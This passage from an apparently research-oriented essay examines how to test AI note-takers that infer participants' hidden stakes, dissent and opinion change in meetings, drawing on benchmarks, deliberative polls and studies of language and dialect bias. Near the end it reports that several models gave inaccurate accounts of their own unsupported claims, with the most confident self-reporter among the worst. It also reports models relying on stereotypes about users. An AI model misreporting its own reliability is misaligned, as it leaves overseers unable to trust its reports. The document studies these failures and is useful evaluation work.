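| Model | Wrong about the others' views | Chose the suggested wrong answer: ambiguous comments | Neutral comments | Stated majority |
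|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 19.9% | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.1% | 19.4% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6% | 59.4% | 11.6% | 61.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B followed the group about equally often whether the majority was stated or only implied, so conformity seems to be its main weakness. Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged the others most often but usually kept to its own decision. A model can therefore be bad at judging what a group thinks without being easily swayed by it. This matters for a note-taker, which never votes but needs to judge what the group thinks.

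The controls don't fully separate the two causes. The ambiguous comments contain arguments, which may themselves change a model's answer. Only that condition includes a question about what the others think, which could also affect the decision. Sheshanarayana and colleagues accept that the comparison doesn't establish a distinct cause. A cleaner control would present the same arguments as notes in the case file, without attributing them to colleagues.

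PHANTOM-BENCH also shows that a record of public decisions can mislead. In 47 per cent of scenarios, at least three of the four Qwen2.5-7B copies chose correctly when alone, but at most one did in public. A note-taker who saw only the public decisions would have had little reason to suspect that most of the group had privately chosen differently.

### Inventing dissent

A system tuned to catch people like Marta may see objections where there are none. Suppose one person in five disagrees with a decision, and 60 per cent of those who disagree hesitate when they reply, compared with 30 per cent of those who agree. Hesitation is then evidence of disagreement, but among 100 people, 12 who disagree and 24 who agree will hesitate. A system that treats every hesitation as an objection will therefore have a dissent precision of 33 per cent.

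Silence can be even less reliable evidence, since dissenters in the mock juries tended to talk more than other jurors.

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models recording speakers' beliefs in a dialogue rarely got a belief plainly wrong. More often, they added beliefs that nothing in the dialogue supported, and the rate was highest in the two longest dialogues. Two dialogues are weak evidence that length matters, but a tester should check whether models invent objections more often in long meetings.

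The test also needs to include people who hesitate for harmless reasons. The tester can select participants who used similar hesitant wording, both those who privately objected and those who were content, and report precision for this group separately. A system that marks them all as opposed is reacting only to the wording.

The note-taker can record that Marta accepted Friday and would need to make some arrangements, which is accurate whether she agrees or objects. If it can ask her privately, a mistaken guess takes only a few seconds of her time, whereas a false objection in a shared summary could lead to an awkward conversation with Priya.

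### Exposing someone who chose to stay quiet

A correct inference can also do harm. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who favoured a different option. In one condition, the junior could send objections privately to an AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The AI also posted counterarguments it had made up, so that the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from the junior.

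Juniors' average rating of how safe they felt to disagree fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.17 with the relay, and their sense of being marginalised rose from 3.46 to 4.42. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the ratings were 4.08 for safety and 2.92 for marginalisation, so the harm seems to come from relaying the junior's views. The interviews suggest that exposure affected juniors less than watching the group dismiss their opinions, after some seniors ignored the messages because they came from an AI. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that designers should treat protecting a dissenter's identity and getting the group to hear that person as separate problems.

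Lee and colleagues point out that anonymity also fails easily in small groups. If the note-taker at the dental practice reports that one unnamed person objects to Friday, Tom and Priya will identify Marta at once, because both of them have argued for the move.

Liu and colleagues recommend that everyone in a meeting consent before a model looks for hidden disagreements, and that everyone be able to see the questions and the combined results. They warn against using the results to monitor or evaluate employees. Equal access stops a manager from secretly analysing her staff. It works well for misunderstandings, which people usually want to clear up, but less well for an objection someone has deliberately withheld, because in a group of three the combined results would show Priya how Marta answered. The system could instead show its inference only to Marta and let her decide whether to raise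 the objection.

A tester can therefore score two outputs separately. The first is a list, seen only by the tester, of the people the system classifies as opposed. Leaving Marta off this list lowers dissent recall. The second is the summary that the group would read, where "Marta accepted Friday" is correct and "Marta is happy with Friday" is an error. "Marta objects because of her son" is true, but it should also count as an error in the summary unless she has agreed to share it.

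## Preferences that change during the discussion

Each estimate of a participant's stake needs to be tied to a point in the discussion. If Marta's stake goes from −9 to −3 when she learns that the late shift ends at six, an estimate of −9 is correct only for the time before she learns this. The tester also has to decide how much of the transcript to give the AI, because a remark from minute 40 can reveal what someone wanted in minute 5, and a mediator in minute 5 wouldn't have heard it yet.

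Marta's stake can change even if she still cares about the same things. The custody arrangement matters to her as much as before, but she has learned that Friday threatens it less. A system that concludes she no longer minds Fridays will be wrong again if Priya later suggests finishing at eight. A tester can catch this mistake by asking the system about the later finish as well as the original plan.

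### Four people who all say yes

At another invented dental practice, four colleagues end a meeting by saying "Fine" to opening on Saturdays. Each privately rated the idea from −10 to +10 before and after the meeting.

| Person | What happened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Learned that Saturday staff get Monday off, and changed his mind | −4 | +3 |
| Ines | Agreed in return for a new scanner | −4 | −4 |
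| Carol | Went along because everyone else seemed keen | −4 | −4 |
| Yusuf | Had never thought about it, and formed a view while listening | No opinion | +3 |

Only Ben's preference changed. Ines made a tactical concession and Carol complied in public, but their ratings of Saturday opening did not change. The tester can distinguish the concession from the compliance by asking what each would say if the scanner fell through. Ines would withdraw her agreement, while Carol would probably still say "Fine". A planner needs to know about the deal with Ines, which is why GroupTravelBench keeps a separate table of what travellers have accepted.

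People who start with no opinion, like Yusuf, are common enough to matter. In the 2022 Deliberative Poll with Meta, Goyal and colleagues report that "no opinion" fell from 7.3 to 3.3 per cent of answers among people who took part, and from 9.4 to 7.6 per cent among people who only filled in the surveys. A system that says Yusuf favoured Saturdays all along attributes to him an initial preference he didn't have. The tester should score him separately because he has no initial number to subtract from his final one.

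The final rating can itself contain some compliance, as in the charity experiment, where groups gained influence by agreeing.

### Scoring a change

Let $g_i^0$ and $g_i^1$ be participant $i$'s private ratings before and after, and $\hat{s}_i^0$ and $\hat{s}_i^1$ the system's estimates. The real and estimated changes are

$$\Delta_i = g_i^1 - g_i^0, \qquad \hat{\Delta}_i = \hat{s}_i^1 - \hat{s}_i^0.$$

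A tester can then report four scores:

- **Accuracy at each time:** the errors $|\hat{s}_i^0 - g_i^0|$ and $|\hat{s}_i^1 - g_i^1|$.
- **Direction:** whether the system correctly says that the rating rose, fell or stayed the same.
- **Size:** the error $|\hat{\Delta}_i - \Delta_i|$.
- **Timing:** how many rounds separate the estimated change from the real one, if participants also gave ratings between rounds.

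The size score can be perfect even when the system has badly misread someone's stake. If the system estimates Marta's stake at 0 before the discussion and +6 after, it gets her 6-point change right, but both estimates are 9 points too high.

The simplest baseline predicts that nobody's preferences change. Suppose 20 of 100 participants move by 3 points and the other 80 do not change. The baseline is right about direction for 80 per cent of the participants, with an average error of 0.6 points. Now suppose a system finds 15 of the 20 changes, with the right size, but also reports a false 2-point change for 30 of the other participants. It is right about direction for 65 per cent of the participants, with an average error of 0.75 points. The system scores worse than the baseline on both measures, although the baseline found none of the real changes. The tester should therefore also report how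 many of the real changes the system found (75 per cent) and how many of its reported changes were real (33 per cent).

People's views often change little in real discussions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 people discuss policies in groups of three, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Between the first and last private ratings, people's views moved by an average of about three-quarters of a point on a 7-point scale, so a prediction of no change would be off by that same amount on average. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people rated their views before and after reading three messages from peers, and the overall distribution of views hardly changed.

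### Why small changes are hard to measure

Subtracting one survey answer from another removes much of what is stable about a person but keeps the random error from both answers. Suppose answers before and after a discussion each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, and correlate at 0.7. The variance of the difference is

$$1 + 1 - 2(0.7) = 0.6.$$

Each answer contributes an error variance of 0.2, which makes 0.4 in total if the errors are independent. Only 0.2 of the 0.6 is real change, so the reliability of the difference is one third. In general, with equal variances, a reliability of $\rho$ for each survey and a correlation of $r$ between them,

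$$\text{reliability of the difference} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}.$$

Perfect estimates of how much each participant really changed would correlate at only about 0.58 (the square root of one third) with the measured changes. Asking two equally good questions in each survey instead of one would raise the reliability of the measured changes from one third to one half, and asking four would raise it to two thirds.

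Difference scores can be reliable when people change by different amounts. Some researchers have concluded from the arithmetic above that these scores are useless, but Rogosa and Willett (1983) dispute that with algebra and a worked example. If a discussion moved some people a lot and others not at all, the two surveys might correlate at only 0.4, and the reliability of the difference would be two thirds. Measured changes are least reliable when everyone moved by about the same amount, or hardly moved.

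Random error also produces changes in a predictable direction. Someone who answers 10 out of 10 probably scored a little high by chance, so their next answer will tend to be lower, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If the average answer is 5 and the two surveys correlate at 0.7 with equal variances, people who first answered 10 will average 8.5 the second time. An AI could therefore often be right by predicting that everyone with a strong view will soften, even if it ignored the discussion.

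The control groups in the Meta polls show how large this effect can be. Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly people's first answers predicted a move back towards the middle. For a typical question in 2022, the correlation was 0.59 among people who deliberated and 0.58 in the control group, which didn't. Two unrelated random answers would give 0.71. If a system sees the first survey, the tester should therefore compare the system with a baseline that moves everyone towards the average by as much as a control group moved.

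### DEBATE: people and their digital twins

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put 2,788 people in the United States into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants first privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and explained their answer. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of their group. Afterwards, they privately rated their agreement and explained their answer again.

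The researchers then replaced each person with a "digital twin", a language model given the person's demographic details, first rating, explanation and first post. The twins continued the discussion among themselves and gave final ratings. The table shows the average error in the twins' changes of private opinion, and how much the spread of opinion within groups (the standard deviation) shrank. In the human groups, the spread changed by −0.10. Models labeled "trained" had been trained on other groups' messages.

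| Model | Error in change, untrained | Error in change, trained | Change in spread, untrained | Change in spread, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 0.90 | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.48 | 1.09 | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.26 | 1.18 | −0.48 | −0.22 |

The untrained twins agreed with each other far too readily. People also tended to move towards their partners' views, but much less strongly. One participant strongly distrusted mainstream news and stayed at 1 throughout. The untrained Llama twin came to agree that fact-checkers and transparency could fix the problem and finished at 6, while the trained twin stayed at 1.

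Training also helped on topics the models hadn't seen. Llama's gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used examples from the test groups to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

An error of 0.90 is hard to judge because Chuang and colleagues compared the models with noisy copies of the human answers and with a formula, but not with a prediction of no change. In Li and colleagues' experiment, that prediction was off by about 0.75 points on a slightly longer scale, so the best twin may be no better than assuming no change. The data are public, so anyone could check this.

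The formula is a classic model of opinion change, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own and their partner's. The version that best fitted the private ratings kept about 92 per cent of the weight on the person's own opinion in each of three rounds, which leaves 79 per cent on the starting opinion by the end. Someone whose partner disagreed by 3 points would move by roughly 0.6 points. Even some of this small movement could be regression to the mean, because the partner of someone with an extreme view usually has a milder one.

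Simulating a person is also a different task from inferring what they think. *DEBATE* includes an easier setting in which the model receives the messages people actually wrote and predicts their final private ratings. Errors were smaller in this setting, which is closer to a note-taker's task. But the model still received each person's first rating, which a note-taker would have to infer. Participants also talked in pairs and had to contribute in every round, so the data can't show whether a system can detect that someone who stayed quiet through a meeting has changed their mind.

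### Simulated voters in a Deliberative Poll

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared simulated opinion changes with the real ones at America in One Room, a 2019 Deliberative Poll of 526 registered voters. They gave each model a voter's party, age, state and ten other characteristics, and asked it to answer as that person before and after reading balanced briefings. They classified each result as a match, an overshoot (right direction but too far), a reversal or rigidity (almost no change).

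Five of the 72 questions were about how people saw supporters of the opposing party. The real voters became slightly less hostile. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, where a negative number means less hostility.

| Who answered | Average change | Distance from the real voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 | Rigidity |
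| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 | Reversal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 | Overshoot |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 | Overshoot |

Of the five models, the one that showed almost no change came closest, but a forecast of no change would have been closer still, with a distance of 0.21. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the method.

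Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The average change was then −0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, which seems right. But the irrelevant articles also reduced the simulated voters' hostility by more than three times as much as a real Deliberative Poll did. A tester should subtract this effect before interpreting the change measured with the briefings. After subtraction, Gemini's change is −0.61, which is still too large but less than half the original figure, and GPT-5.1's is +1.25.

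A more basic problem with the comparison, which Wali and Tayyab acknowledge, is that the voters also discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts, while the models mostly just read. Letting simulated voters see each other's answers reduced GPT-5.1's change to +0.17 but raised Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. Even a perfect match on the average wouldn't show that the simulation had changed the right people's minds. It could show softer views among Democrats who hadn't changed their minds and no change among the Republicans whose views had softened.

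### Scenes written to contain a change

*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* introduces SocialMindChange, a benchmark of 1,200 stories that each follow four characters through five linked scenes. The multiple-choice questions cover what a supportive character should say next and how each character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions will change as a result.

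A language model wrote the characters' relationships, the changes in their mental states and the dialogue. Human annotators rejected between 11 and 18 per cent of the material at each stage. The answer key therefore records changes the model planned for fictional characters rather than changes in real people's minds.

Graduate students answered 76.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The best of nine models, GPT-4o, scored 48.9 per cent. It scored 62 to 77 per cent when choosing what to say next, but 33 to 41 per cent when predicting or explaining a change. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing on most multiple-choice tests, so it may often have given answers in an unusable format.

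In 14 to 22 per cent of cases, GPT-4o chose the right change after misreading the characters' state beforehand. It got both right in only 9 or 10 per cent. A test that asked only about changes would have given it credit in both groups of cases. In longer stories with seven scenes, accuracy fell from 46 per cent for the first change to 21 per cent for the third, then recovered to about 30. Removing the later scenes raised accuracy on the third change to 35 per cent, so those scenes seem to have caused part of the drop. A system that reads a long meeting may therefore be least reliable about changes in the middle.

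The stories also make characters' mental states unusually easy to infer. The instructions required characters' words and actions to reflect their mental states, and the researchers discarded stories in which beliefs changed abruptly without explanation. This excludes people like Carol, who agrees aloud but objects privately, and anyone who changes their mind without saying why.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) has a better answer key for timing because it assigns each change of belief to a particular turn in a conversation between two simulated speakers, usually between the fourth and the eighth. A tester can check whether a model correctly identifies what a speaker believed before and after that turn. But the speakers have to signal each change with set wording, so a keyword search might find it.

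### Asking between rounds

With real people, the tester can find out when a preference changed by pausing the discussion. A 30-minute meeting might stop three times, for 20 seconds each, while everyone privately rates the options on their phones. The system then estimates each person's rating at each pause, using only the transcript up to that point.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants rated a policy at the start, after a seven-minute activity and after the group discussion. Some spent the seven minutes talking to an AI that asked about their reasoning, while others watched an irrelevant video.

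| Average movement on the 7-point scale | Talked to the AI | Watched the video |
|---|---|---|
| During the activity | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| During the discussion | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| From start to finish | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The two groups look much the same when only the first and last ratings are compared. The middle rating shows that people who talked to the AI made more of their change before the discussion began. An AI note-taker that attributed all of the change to the discussion would be wrong about when it happened, and perhaps about why.

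Researchers can take more frequent measurements. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) collected people's beliefs after each turn as GPT-5 tried to persuade them, in 255 short conversations. Their beliefs changed along different paths, which surveys given only before and after would have missed. Each conversation involved only one person and the model, though, and stopping a group of six after every turn to ask about their preferences would ruin the meeting.

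Frequent readings also pick up more noise. Among the people who watched the video, 17 per cent changed their rating without learning anything new about the policy. A tester who treats every one-point change in rating as a change of mind will mark a sensible system wrong. It is safer to count a change only if it is at least, say, two points and is still there at the next pause.

The bigger problem is that asking people for their opinions may settle or change those opinions. A first survey can do this too, and participants are asked again at every pause. Li and colleagues kept their first survey to a single question about the policy so that it wouldn't prompt people to reflect. Pauses also give everyone time to think, which could make the rest of the discussion calmer or more guarded than usual.

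The random split that measures the effect of a first survey works here too. Half the groups report their preferences every time, and the other half only at the first and last readings. Another option is to ask each person at only one of the three pauses, chosen at random. This disturbs people less and still shows when the group's preferences shifted overall, but it can't show in which round an individual's preferences changed.

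## Differences in accuracy across languages and ways of speaking

In an invented meeting, a bakery owner asks three bakers whether they could start at four in the morning instead of seven. Each is a single parent with a young child and has privately rated the change at −8. Dan says, "I can't do four. There'd be nobody at home with my daughter." Mina says, "Four might be a little difficult, because of my son." Pavel, speaking his second language, says, "I can't do four," but the transcription software writes "I can do four." An AI note-taker then reports that Dan objects, Mina has a slight reservation and Pavel is available.

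### Three causes of a gap

Mina's remark is weaker evidence than Dan's, since people also say "a little difficult" about small inconveniences. The note-taker may also have misinterpreted it, if people who share her way of speaking would have taken it as a refusal. The private record may be less reliable for some people than for others. If the form is only in English, Pavel may misread the scale and enter +8, and the tester will then count a correct inference as an error.

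Skilled human readers help to separate the first two causes, provided they know the speaker's language or dialect well. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the system's accuracy for direct and indirect speakers, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the human readers' accuracy for the same people. Then

$$A_1 - A_2 = (H_1 - H_2) + \big[(H_2 - A_2) - (H_1 - A_1)\big].$$

Suppose the system scores 80 per cent for direct speakers and 60 per cent for indirect speakers, while human readers score 85 and 75. The human readers also score 10 points lower for indirect speakers, so those speakers' words or records are probably harder to work with. The other 10 points of the system's 20-point gap are specific to the system.

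To check the records, the tester can compare the reliability of the two groups' private answers. Suppose reliability is 0.81 in one group and 0.64 in the other, and a system's estimates correlate with the answers at 0.72 and 0.64, respectively. The system is then equally good at inferring both groups' true attitudes, and the gap between the correlations comes entirely from the difference in the forms' reliability.

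Pavel's case differs because his words were clear but never reached the model. The tester can measure this loss by running the system on the automatic transcript and then on a copy that a person has corrected against the recording.

### XToM: one negotiation in five languages

*XToM* comes closest to measuring how language affects inferences about priorities. It includes 300 of the camping negotiations that Chan and colleagues labelled. GPT-4o translated them from English into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and native speakers corrected the translations. The table shows how often each of four models, out of the ten tested, got a camper's whole ranking of food, water and firewood right.

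| Model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.5% | 57.8% | 63.7% | 62.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 42.6% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8% | 48.7% | 56.3% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.2% | 47.2% | 51.5% | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, told to think step by step | 66.7% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

All four models did worse in Chinese, French and Japanese than in English, but the hardest language varied by model. Prompting Qwen3 to reason step by step cut its gap between English and French from 19 points to 10.

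The published scores have no margins of error. With just under 600 questions in each language, the difference between a model's scores in two languages has a standard error of roughly 3 points if the answers are independent. DeepSeek R1's 11-point gap between English and Japanese is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-4o's 2-point gap between English and German could be. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

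Another part of *XToM* tests whether the models understood some languages less well, using questions about conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say. GPT-4o answered 88 to 92 per cent of the factual questions correctly in every language, but only 47 to 59 per cent of the questions about what characters believed. Poor comprehension of the text can't explain most of its errors about beliefs. DeepSeek R1 did worse on the belief questions in English, with 76 per cent correct, than in the other four languages, with 82 to 84 per cent.

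Translation keeps the offers, the arguments and their order the same. The researchers also replaced names with labels such as "Person 1" so that names wouldn't suggest where someone came from. The corrected translations scored at least 99 out of 100 for quality. A high score doesn't mean that a Japanese reader would infer the same priorities from the Japanese version, and the answer key is still based on what graduate students inferred from the English.

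Translation also doesn't show how people would have bargained in their own language. When one camper writes, "Yeah, that's not going to work for me," a good Japanese translation keeps the bluntness, whether or not a Japanese camper would have refused so bluntly. *XToM* therefore tests how well models interpret English speakers' bargaining when it is presented in five languages. Lim and colleagues studied restaurant chats originally written in Japanese, but these have no English counterpart for comparison.

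### Dialects, hedging and transcription errors

Research on dialect has mostly measured how models judge the speakers. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired sentences in seven regional dialects with the same sentences in standard German. Every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and was also biased in decisions about them. Labelling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than the dialect itself did. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for African American English. Nine of ten models associated it with more negative adjectives when describing a possible neighbour, and all ten did so for a possible roommate.

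These biases matter, but they don't show whether a model misjudges the speaker's stakes. It could describe a Bavarian baker in unflattering terms and still correctly infer that he can't start at four.

There is a little more evidence on indirect speech. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts who reviewed a model's judgements about politeness found it reliable on plain signals such as "please" and "thank you", but it often read too much politeness into "I think", "maybe" and "could you". It was also less reliable on indirect or culturally dependent politeness. The nearest result on stakes is the small effect of an accommodating tone in the frozen negotiations, but language models wrote those messages, so people's own indirect speech remains to be tested.

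The transcript of a spoken meeting may already contain more errors for some speakers than for others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, most of which included many second-language speakers. They compared word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The average gap between a standard accent and the worst-served accent ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern English speakers, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented compared with mainstream US English. The gap narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Picking the worst of up to 22 accents exaggerates the gap somewhat, as it does with the worst-speaker score.

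Word error rate counts all words equally, but "can't" matters far more than "the" for inferring Pavel's stake. *OSynth* (2026) found that transcription errors in meetings mainly affected names, numbers, dates and technical terms. A wrong date could hide why someone objects. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that software may also drop words or attribute them to the wrong speaker, which word error rates only partly capture. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that language models can produce useful summaries despite errors in the words and speaker labels. But if Pavel says nothing else about the early start, the model cannot recover the missing "not".

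Hesitations are a particular problem. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites findings that Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, gets only 56 per cent of disfluent words right, and that second-language learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers. A transcript may therefore omit an "um" that showed a native speaker's reluctance but keep one that only showed a learner was looking for a word. Suppose that, among people who are content with a plan, second-language speakers are twice as likely to hesitate as native speakers. A system that treats every hesitation as an objection will then wrongly mark them as opposed twice as often.

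Participants may also have misunderstood each other. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025) examined 14 two-person meetings in which the participants spoke different languages and relied on machine translation. Annotators marked 222 misunderstandings and attributed 36.5 per cent of them to translation errors. The participants acknowledged only 57 per cent of the 222. If Pavel agrees to a mistranslated proposal, a system that correctly interprets his "yes" as agreement will still be wrong about what he wants.

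None of these studies measured how accurately an AI infers what dialect or second-language speakers have at stake, and no other study seems to have done so. Researchers could use KODIS to measure this accuracy for people from different countries, because it includes participants from more than 75 countries and a private record of what mattered to each person.

### When identity replaces evidence

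Suppose the note-taker had put Mina at −8 because it associates women with childcare, and would have made the same estimate for a woman who wanted to start at four. The estimate for Mina would still be exactly right, so the tester would probably conclude, wrongly, that the note-taker had understood her hint.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, measured how stereotyped topics change what a model assumes about a user. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Only some users state their age, gender, race or social class at the start. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from a model's internal activity.

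When users talked about things stereotypically associated with Asian people, without stating their race, the probe classed them as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time for the small model Gemma 2, compared with 7.4 per cent for neutral topics. When users asked the models directly about their own race or another characteristic, at most 2 per cent of the answers named the stereotyped group. A tester who only asks a system whether it has made assumptions about someone could therefore miss those assumptions.

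In other conversations, the topics clashed with the user's stated identity, as when a man asked about clothing design. In these cases, the probe of Llama 3.1 gave the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. However, the stereotyped gender also appeared more often in Gemma's advice and stories, by 8 to 26 percentage points. The three models were small and are now old. The study also measured assumptions about identity, which may or may not affect inferences about stakes.

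In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested the claims 12 models made about individuals. They gave the models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift. Another model checked each claim against those three facts alone, so a lucky guess still counted as unsupported. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 per cent of claims were unsupported. The figure across all the models was 40 per cent when the task was to say what stressed the user most, which is close to asking about a stake.

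As a useful addition to an accuracy score, the tester can ask the system to quote the words behind each estimate, then have someone check whether those words would support the same estimate for a person of another age, sex or nationality.

People whose preferences go against the stereotype provide a stronger test. Suppose 80 per cent of the older workers at a company want a quiet staff trip, and the rest want white-water rafting. A system that ignores the conversation and assumes every older worker wants quiet will be right 80 per cent of the time. A system that correctly infers what 70 per cent of them want from what they say, and assumes the others want quiet, will be right 94 per cent of the time.

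The tester can instead use older workers' private answers to recruit equal numbers who want quiet and who want rafting. The system that falls back on the stereotype will score 100 per cent for those who want quiet and 70 per cent for those who want rafting. The 30-point difference is the share of its answers that came from the stereotype. With real people, the two groups may differ in how openly they talk, so the tester should check whether human readers who don't know anyone's age find one group's preferences harder to infer.

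### A matched test of speaking style

Comparing Dan's results with Mina's can't isolate the effect of style, because they may differ in other ways. A matched test gives the same person's part two wordings:

1. **Fix the stakes.** Mina's is −8 in every version, from her form or a payoff table.
2. **Write both versions.** In one, Mina says, "I can't start at four because of my son." In the other, she says, "Four might be a little difficult, because of my son." Everyone else's lines stay the same. For a test of language, the whole dialogue appears in both languages, and half the dialogues should start in each, so that neither language always gets the translated text.
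3. **Check equivalence.** Native speakers who haven't seen the form or table read one version each and estimate Mina's stake. If their estimates agree across versions, the system's should too. If not, the indirect version contains less evidence, and their difference shows how much of the gap to expect.
4. **Compare errors for the same role.** The system reads each version in a separate session. Across many dialogues, every role should get the indirect wording equally often.

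As with padded transcripts, testers should keep the pairs that the native speakers disagree about. They can report results separately for the equivalent pairs and the full set.

A rewritten line only imitates how someone speaks, so the tester should also check the result on natural conversations, with private forms in each participant's preferred language.

### Reporting the gap

Matched versions allow a more precise comparison than two separate groups of people. If the system is right only about the direct version in $b$ of $n$ pairs, and only about the indirect version in $c$ of them, the gap and its standard error are

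$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 200 pairs, $b = 50$ and $c = 20$, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 23 points. When several pairs come from the same dialogue, the tester should resample whole dialogues instead.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. In these invented results, everyone privately opposes a plan. The average signed error is the estimate minus the true rating, so a positive number means the system underestimates how much people mind.

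| Speakers | Accuracy | Average size of error | Average signed error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 1.5 | 0.0 | 79% |
| Indirect | 60% | 3.2 | +2.9 | 77% |
| Second-language | 60% | 3.2 | −2.6 | 61% |

The system understates the objections of indirect speakers and exaggerates those of second-language speakers by the same amount, so pooling the two groups would give a signed error close to zero. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which tests speech models for stereotypes about age and gender, scores each group separately to keep such errors from canceling out.

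The system's confidence falls along with its accuracy for second-language speakers, as it should, so a mediator would know to ask them what they want. For people who speak indirectly, its confidence is 17 points too high.

Systems' reports of their own reliability are a poor way to choose between products. Sun and colleagues asked each model to identify its own unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13 per cent, but had the highest, 49 per cent. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more, although with so few models this could be due to chance. Within a single model, the self-reports did help identify the less reliable answers. A company could therefore use a system's confidence to decide which participants to ask, after checking that confidence against private answers from each group of speakers.
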